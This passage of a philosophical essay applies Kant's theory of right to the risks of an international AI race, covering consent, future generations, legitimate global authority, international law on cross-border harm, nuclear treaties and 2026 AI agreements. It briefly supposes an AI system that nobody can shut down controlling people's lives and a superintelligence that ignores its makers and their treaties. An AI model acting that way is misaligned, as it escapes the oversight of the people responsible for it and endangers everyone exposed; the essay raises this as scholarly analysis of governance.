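Her government can sometimes accept the risk on her behalf. Suppose the farmer lives in a republic whose elected parliament, after an open debate, accepts a common limit on AI risk that also binds the racing states. If she voted for the losing side, she is in the same position as any outvoted citizen. Kant lets representatives consent to war on citizens' behalf (section 4), and it would be odd if they could never consent to a smaller danger. A dictator who signed the same agreement would have a much weaker claim to speak for her.

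An individual's complaint also does not give her a veto over every risky project or entitle another state to fight on her behalf. Meckstroth's history gives reason for caution about such wars. Vitoria thought he was defending a universal right when he justified Spain's war, and Kyslan finds the same colonial rhetoric in President Putin's claim that Russia entered Ukraine to "denazify" it. A great power that bombed its rival's data centres could likewise say that it was protecting the farmer, although she would not have asked it to, even if she might be grateful.

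Kant's article does little to help the farmer escape. Hospitality protects people in danger by letting them go somewhere else. Rajković Perović, in *The Principle of Universal Hospitality and the Refugee Rights*, expects climate change to create a new class of refugees, and many of them will at least be able to find a safer place to live. If an AI catastrophe endangered everyone, the farmer could not escape by becoming a refugee. So she needs a right that others not create the danger, though it is uncertain who could hear her complaint (section 8).

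### People who are not yet born

A catastrophe might also harm people who do not exist yet. Huber's version of cosmopolitan right leaves them out because his earth dwellers are all alive at the same time. Future people cannot visit us, trade with us or affect us in any other way. That alone does not exclude them from Kant's theory, since he says in the 1795 footnote that a state of war exists even if only one side can influence the other (section 5), though he was thinking of two parties who are both alive.

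Suppose someone buries a bomb with a timer set for 100 years, and it kills a girl of ten. She had no rights when he buried it, but she has the innate right of freedom when it goes off, and his action violates that right then. In the same way, a government could wrong people in the next century by releasing an AI system that nobody can shut down and that controls their lives.

The non-identity problem is the objection that these people would have no complaint because, without the AI programme, other couples would have met and other children would have been born. This objection is less serious for a Kantian than for someone who defines a wrong as making a person worse off. In §28 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:280–281), Kant says that parents bring a child into the world without its consent and therefore owe it care. Parents who neglect their child wrong it, even though it would not have existed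 with other parents and so cannot say that it would have been better off with them.

Kant comes closest to the subject in his 1784 essay on enlightenment (8:39). He says there that one generation may not commit the next to a religious creed it could never correct, and that later generations may reject any such decision. People who had lost control to an AI system would be unable to do so.

Extinction is different because, if the catastrophe killed everyone next year, the children who would otherwise have been born in the next century would never exist. Under a theory based on the rights of persons, nobody would have wronged them. In Kant's theory of Right, the victims of extinction are therefore the people alive at the time. Many people think the loss of all future generations would be the worst thing about extinction. They may be right, but they need a reason from outside Kant's theory.

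A gamble that succeeds is similar. If the government takes its one-in-fifty risk this year and nothing goes wrong, the farmer and her infant son can still complain, because they were exposed to it. A girl born ten years later was not, so she could complain only if some danger remained when she was born, for example because the government had let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model and nobody could withdraw them.

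## What could authorise a risk that everyone bears

The farmer already lives with risks that her parliament has approved, such as lorries driving past her gate and a chemical works operating upstream. On Kant's view, these risks need not wrong her, because the laws that permit them are her laws too. A risk from AI could in principle be rightful in the same way. Kant never described a body that could approve such a risk for the whole world, but his reasons for thinking that people need common institutions suggest four conditions it would have to meet.

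### Four conditions

Everyone exposed to the risk must have a part in the decision, since people who decide for others can always wrong them (section 4). Agreement among separate individuals is not enough. In the first appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:371), Kant distinguishes each person's wish to live under a lawful constitution from the united will of them all, and says that only the united will can create one. Suppose pollsters reached all 8.2 billion people and most said they would accept some risk for AI's benefits. Each would have a different risk and a different programme in mind, so they would not have decided anything. People need a procedure that turns their opinions into one rule, and they can take part in it through representatives.

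The rules must also be public and bind the people who make them. Before a government starts training a system, it should be able to read how much risk anyone may create and how inspectors will measure it.

Someone other than the developer has to judge whether a programme stays within the limit, because a state that certifies its own laboratory is judging its own case, even if its scientists are honest.

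Finally, states need assurance that others will comply. Kant does not require anyone to respect a neighbour's possessions without a guarantee of the same in return. Without inspections, careful states would have to trust reckless ones to observe a limit on AI.

Even a body that met all four conditions could not authorise every risk. If a world parliament voted to accept an even chance of human extinction, the outvoted could still object that no law that gambles with everyone's freedom at such odds is compatible with that freedom. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz (2024) similarly holds that an international authority must meet minimal standards of justice, however its members vote.

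### Six candidates

| Candidate | Includes everyone exposed? | Public rules? | Impartial judge? | Assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National vote | No, foreigners have no vote | Yes, at home | For citizens only | None about rivals |
| US–China agreement | No, it leaves out 79% of people | Possibly | Each side judges the other | Some, with inspections |
| Coalition of democracies | No | Yes | Among members | None about outsiders |
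| Voluntary federation | Only if every people joins | Yes | If members accept one | Weak, since members can leave |
| UN bodies | Nearly every state | Yes | Weak, since the racing states have vetoes | Weak |
| World state | Yes, if it is representative | Yes | Yes | Strong |

An agreement between the United States and China could not authorise a risk to the farmer, because two states are still only particular wills. But neither state needs her permission to restrict itself. If both promised to stop training above some limit, she would be safer and would have reason to complain only about whatever risk they continued to create.

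A coalition of democracies would answer to more voters, but it would still exclude the Chinese villager and perhaps the farmer. It would also give its members little assurance. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent arms races, because if one country develops AI-powered weapons, others have a reason to follow. A coalition could still be a useful start if it were open to any state that accepted its rules.

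The UN General Assembly gives nearly every state a seat, but it can only recommend a limit on AI. The Security Council can bind all members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could block a ruling against its own AI programme.

### Why Kant settled for a federation

The world state does best in the table, and Kant holds that in theory states should submit to common coercive laws. But he settles for a voluntary league against war as a substitute for the world republic (section 1).

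One of Kant's arguments is that a state of many peoples would be a contradiction (8:354). A state has a lawgiver and subjects, so many peoples in one state would become one people, and there would be no law between peoples. This is not very convincing, because Texans live under both state and federal law and are still Texans. Kant knew of this kind of union, since in §61 of the *Doctrine of Right* he contrasts a congress that states can dissolve with the constitution of the American states.

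Kant also gives a practical reason for accepting a league, which is that states do not want a world republic (8:357). If we insist on a republic, we may get nothing, whereas a league could at least hold back war, though he admits that war could still break out at any time. This explains why someone might accept a league for now, but it does not show that a league has all the authority a republic would have.

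Kant gives a different kind of reason when he warns against "universal monarchy" (8:367). He would rather have separate states, even with the constant danger of war, than one power that outgrew the rest and absorbed them. He thinks laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that such an empire would therefore become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy.

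That warning is about conquest, so it does not directly apply to a world republic that peoples founded by agreement. In §61 (6:350), however, Kant extends the worry about size to any union of states, arguing that a union covering too large an area could no longer govern or protect its members. Distance matters less now that a judge can question a witness on another continent by video. A modern reader may worry more about the opposite danger, a world government so effective that nobody could escape it.

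### Whether one state's dominance would be a despotism

Suppose a government wins the AI race. Its AI can disable any foreign army and monitor any foreign laboratory, and no other state can build a rival system. The government promises not to annex any country.

Kant calls a government despotic when it carries out laws it has made itself, so that the ruler's private will replaces the public will (8:352). The winning state would decide which AI programmes other countries could run, and it would also look for violations and punish them. It might be a model republic at home, with an independent parliament and courts, but its rule over AI would be despotic in relation to the farmer because none of those institutions would answer to her.

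The government could point out that this is far less than universal monarchy, since her country would keep its own schools, taxes and courts. That difference matters, but her country would keep them only as long as the winner allowed it to, much like Pettit's slave with a kind master (section 3).

Kant took some comfort in thinking that universal monarchy faces natural obstacles. Differences of language and religion keep peoples apart, and distance weakens the law. AI could remove some of these obstacles. It can translate between languages, and automated officials could watch a farm 10,000 kilometres away as closely as one next door. A despotism with these tools would be more frightening than the one Kant described, because it might never collapse into the anarchy he predicted.

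If Kant's ranking is right, a world of dangerous rivals is better than a world in which one of them rules the rest. Kant made this comparison when most people could expect to survive a war. Someone who expects the AI race to kill everyone could reasonably reverse the ranking, since people might one day overthrow a despot but could not undo extinction.

A defender of the winning state could also quote Kant's hope that a powerful and enlightened republic would become the centre of a growing federation (8:356), but in his account other states join by choice. Kant warns that someone who has power will not let the people prescribe laws to him (8:371). A government that meant to found a federation would therefore have to bind itself to the terms before it won, while other states could still hold it to them.

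### Authority without a world state

Stilz proposes something between a league that anyone can leave and a world state that governs everything. She thinks an international climate authority could be legitimate if it dealt only with cooperation that justice requires, met minimal standards of justice, had the support of a qualified majority of the world's peoples, and left each people room to run its own affairs. A legitimate authority, in her sense, may make rules and impose serious penalties for breaking them, and others must not obstruct it.

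Stilz argues that a people's right to govern itself does not cover actions that destroy other peoples' homes, basic rights or self-government, so a rich country's high emissions are not an internal matter. The same reasoning applies to an AI programme that could kill foreigners. But even honest peoples will disagree about where to set the limit and who should bear the burden, and Stilz follows Kant in thinking they need a common authority to settle this.

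Some climate scholars expect a small club of great powers to write the rules and impose them on everyone else. Stilz objects to this even if the club would solve the problem, because its members would become legislators for the world and treat everyone else's judgement as worthless. An occupying army does not gain the right to rule a country by keeping order there. This is also a good reply to the view that Washington and Beijing could settle the world's level of AI risk between them, as long as they chose a sensible one.

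Simple majorities would not solve the problem. If votes were weighted by population, seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could outvote the rest, since they contain just over half of the world's people. If states voted equally, the 97 smallest of the UN's 193 members could outvote the rest while representing less than 4 per cent of humanity. Stilz would count peoples, but she would also require separate majorities, for instance in both the Global North and the Global South. An AI authority could similarly require a majority of the states that build advanced systems and a majority of those that do not. But if only the United States and China counted as builders, either could block every proposal.

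It is unclear how China would be represented. Stilz does not insist on Western-style elections, but she thinks a government can speak for its people only if it protects their basic rights and gives them some way to withdraw its authority. Where a government fails this test, she would look for other representatives, such as civil society groups. The Chinese government would be unlikely to join an authority that gave its seat to someone else, and without its participation the authority could give little assurance about Chinese AI.

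Enforcement is also harder for AI than for the climate. Stilz would let the authority order trade sanctions against states that refused to cooperate, after a public process had shown that their reasons were unreasonable. The more optimistic studies she cites find that sanctions work in about a third of cases. That success rate may be tolerable for emissions, because the authority can make progress while a few states cheat, but a single state that breaks a limit on superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent.

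### The law on harm across borders

Some law already covers dangers that cross borders. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms in Washington State, and an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. This and later cases gave rise to a general duty of states to take proper care that activities on their territory do not cause significant harm to other countries.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the details in draft articles in 2001. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe advanced AI. A state must assess the danger, notify the countries at risk and consult them. If they cannot agree, the state may still go ahead after taking the other countries' interests into account. The racing government must therefore consult the farmer's country but can make the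 decision alone. The articles also cover only harm through physical consequences, so lawyers could dispute whether they apply to an AI system that spreads through computer networks.

A state can break its duties on cross-border risk without harming anyone. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road along its border river without first assessing the danger to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. This supports the view that recklessness can be a wrong even when no harm results (section 3).

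The court went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system even if they have not joined the climate treaties, and that they owe this duty to all other states. A government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. If the same reasoning covered AI, the racing government could not defend itself by saying a company had trained the model. But the opinion is about the environment, so extending it to AI would take further legal argument.

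Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the farmer's country probably could not sue either of them. It could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI, as Vanuatu and its allies did on climate change. The opinion would not bind states or stop the race, but the court, rather than the racing governments, would have stated what those governments owe everyone else.

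### What nuclear treaties achieved

Nuclear tests put bystanders at risk in much the same way as the racing government does. Fallout from explosions in the atmosphere drifted over countries that had no nuclear weapons and no say in the tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and most other countries later joined them. The three powers did not need the bystanders' authority for this agreement, because they were limiting their own actions.

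The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid every nuclear explosion. It has never entered into force, because 44 listed countries must all ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not. Its stations nevertheless monitor the world for explosions, which gives states some of the assurance the treaty was meant to provide. AI training is harder to monitor, because outsiders cannot tell from a data centre's buildings what the models inside can do (section 6).

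The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has about 190 members but treats them unequally. It recognises five nuclear powers, those that had exploded a bomb before 1967, and requires the other members to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. An AI treaty on this pattern would reward the states that had developed AI fastest before it was signed.

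### Agreements on AI in late 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another dialogue in November, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. A week later Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 11 November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped to use the coming Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to arrange risk warnings and compare testing standards with China, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

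An incident channel could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, and the farmer should welcome it. But none of these arrangements limits how much risk either country may create.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, an agreement between Trump and six technology companies, commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". If independent auditors could stop a release, the accord would be better than that summary suggests. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. That would improve assurance among the American companies,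 but the accord would still be a domestic law that the farmer had no part in making.

The UN's efforts include far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can discuss it. Neither body can forbid anything, but the panel could help with impartial judgement, since countries without AI laboratories would no longer have to rely on the racing states' figures.

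In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Asking for both is sensible, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no authority to accept it on other people's behalf. The statement leaves open which public would have to agree. From a Kantian point of view, that public should include everyone, not only people in the country with the laboratory.

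A ban also needs authority, because it restricts what people may do, but it is easier to justify than a permission. All states could obey it at the same time without endangering one another, and where a programme clearly threatens everyone's life, stopping it removes an obstacle to freedom.

An international group of academics and peace campaigners has applied Kant's peace project to superintelligence. Its draft Universal Global Peace Treaty would commit states not to wage war on one another and come into force once 40 had ratified it. A companion convention would forbid them to develop or keep superintelligent weapons. The group expects governments to join partly out of self-interest and partly out of concern for their standing among other states. It also hopes that if a government ordered a superintelligence to attack, the superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence of what humanity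 wants.

That last hope is slim, since a system that ignored its makers might also ignore their treaties. The draft is also mainly about war, and an accident in a civilian laboratory would not break a promise of peace. Its supporters could answer that governments race to develop AI largely because they fear war. Albert Einstein thought much the same about nuclear weapons. While governments were debating an American plan for international control of atomic energy, he remarked that it was not feasible to abolish a single weapon without abolishing war. Social Europe's *Kant, Einstein and ‘perpetual peace’* quotes the remark. The partial test ban suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about limits on how states develop a weapon.

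### What a state may do in the meantime

No existing body meets all four conditions, but Kant does not expect states to wait for one before acting. Under his theory of provisional right, people may act before they share a common law if they act in a way that prepares for one. He also describes a permissive law (8:347–348), which lets someone keep for a time what he acquired in a way the law now forbids.

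Kant's example comes from his rule that no state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A king whose grandfather inherited a neighbouring country may delay restoring its freedom if haste would defeat the purpose. But the ban on new acquisitions applies immediately, so he may not buy another country while he waits.

For AI, this suggests treating existing systems differently from new ones. A government could let hospitals keep using models they already depend on while states negotiated, but that permission would not cover training a more dangerous successor. The comparison is imperfect because an old model can also be dangerous. If it clearly fails the test of equal liberty, each further day of use exposes people to that danger again.

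The racing government might cite another passage, in which Kant says that nobody can demand that a state give up even a despotic constitution while its neighbours might swallow it up (8:373). It could argue that if a threatened state may put off justice, perhaps it may also put off safety. But Kant is discussing domestic reform, where delay mostly harms the state's own subjects, and not the creation of new dangers for third countries.

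A state can also restrain itself without waiting for a treaty. In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. French leaders publicly announced that the tests would stop, and in 1974 the court held that these announcements legally bound France, although no other state had promised anything in return. A government could announce a limit on its AI programme in the same way. It could also tell other countries about dangerous tests in advance and let their experts inspect the results. None of this would authorise the remaining risk, but it would make it easier to believe the government's claim that it is acting provisionally.

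### When delay becomes permanent

A critic will say that such permissions never end. Three of the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in 1968, and France and China did the same when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. All five still have nuclear weapons. They could say every year that the time was not yet right, and the first state to build superintelligence could easily do the same.

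If the king waits another year to free the neighbouring country, its people suffer the same injustice for another year, but each year that a government continues a risky programme adds to the total chance of a catastrophe. If the annual chance is 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.995²⁰) and about 22 per cent over 50. A risk that seems tolerable for a short transition may therefore be intolerable if the transition lasts two generations.

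Kant's main safeguard is that rulers must sincerely accept the need for change and keep moving towards it (8:372). This is weak by his own standards, since Right deals with outward conduct and nobody can inspect a ruler's sincerity. A better safeguard would be for a government to announce that its programme will stop on a fixed date unless an international body has approved it by then. A government that wanted to continue would then have a reason to finish the negotiations, unlike the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lose nothing by waiting.

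A rival could exploit the deadline by dragging out the talks while it secretly raced ahead. A government could reduce this danger by keeping its limit only while the rival accepts inspections, but the rival could then end the limit by refusing them. Any workable arrangement must leave some of this risk with the states that hold back first.

### Acting alone for everyone's benefit

The racing government has one more defence, which does not depend on its rival. It can argue that advanced AI might cure cancer and end poverty, and that people will die while diplomats negotiate voting rules.

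Kant lists among the tricks of dishonest politicians the excuse that it is a trifle for a large state to swallow a small one if the world supposedly gains by it (8:385). He also discusses a large state that wants to annex a small country lying between two of its parts, and answers that an injustice can be very great even if its victim is small (8:384). He adds that love of humanity and respect for people's rights are both duties, but respect for rights comes first, so anyone who wants to enjoy the feeling of doing good must first make sure that he has wronged nobody.

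In his 1793 essay, Kant says that a paternal government treats its subjects as children who cannot judge what is good for them, and he calls it the greatest despotism imaginable (8:290–291). A government that decides what is good for foreigners seems worse, because they cannot even vote it out.

A good reply from the other side is that the farmer would share in the gains from AI, whereas a state that is absorbed by another ceases to exist so that others may gain. About 60 million people die every year. If AI arrived a year sooner and prevented one in 20 of those deaths, it would save three million people. The invented catastrophe in section 2 had an expected toll of 820,000 deaths. On those figures, the farmer and her son may be safer with the programme than without it, and refusing it in the name of her freedom could lead to her death. Some countries might also hold up an agreement merely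 to extract a bribe.

Stilz's theory can deal with the last point, because an unreasonable refusal does not block an authority backed by a qualified majority. The rest of the reply is harder to answer. Caution also leads to deaths, and any body that set a limit on AI risk would have to count them. But this does not entitle one government to do the counting for everyone, especially one that expects to gain the most and chooses the figures itself. Those figures can change the result, since the same calculation would favour waiting if AI prevented one death in 100 instead of one in 20.

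The farmer is able to give or refuse consent, and her country has a government that can respond to a request. If the racing government trusts its figures, it can publish them, offer other countries a share of the benefits and ask them to accept the risk. If it expects them to refuse, it has some reason to suspect that the bargain is worse for them than it claims. Emergencies do not always leave time to ask. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient, and if a plague were spreading and only a new AI system could stop it, few people would want to wait for a vote.
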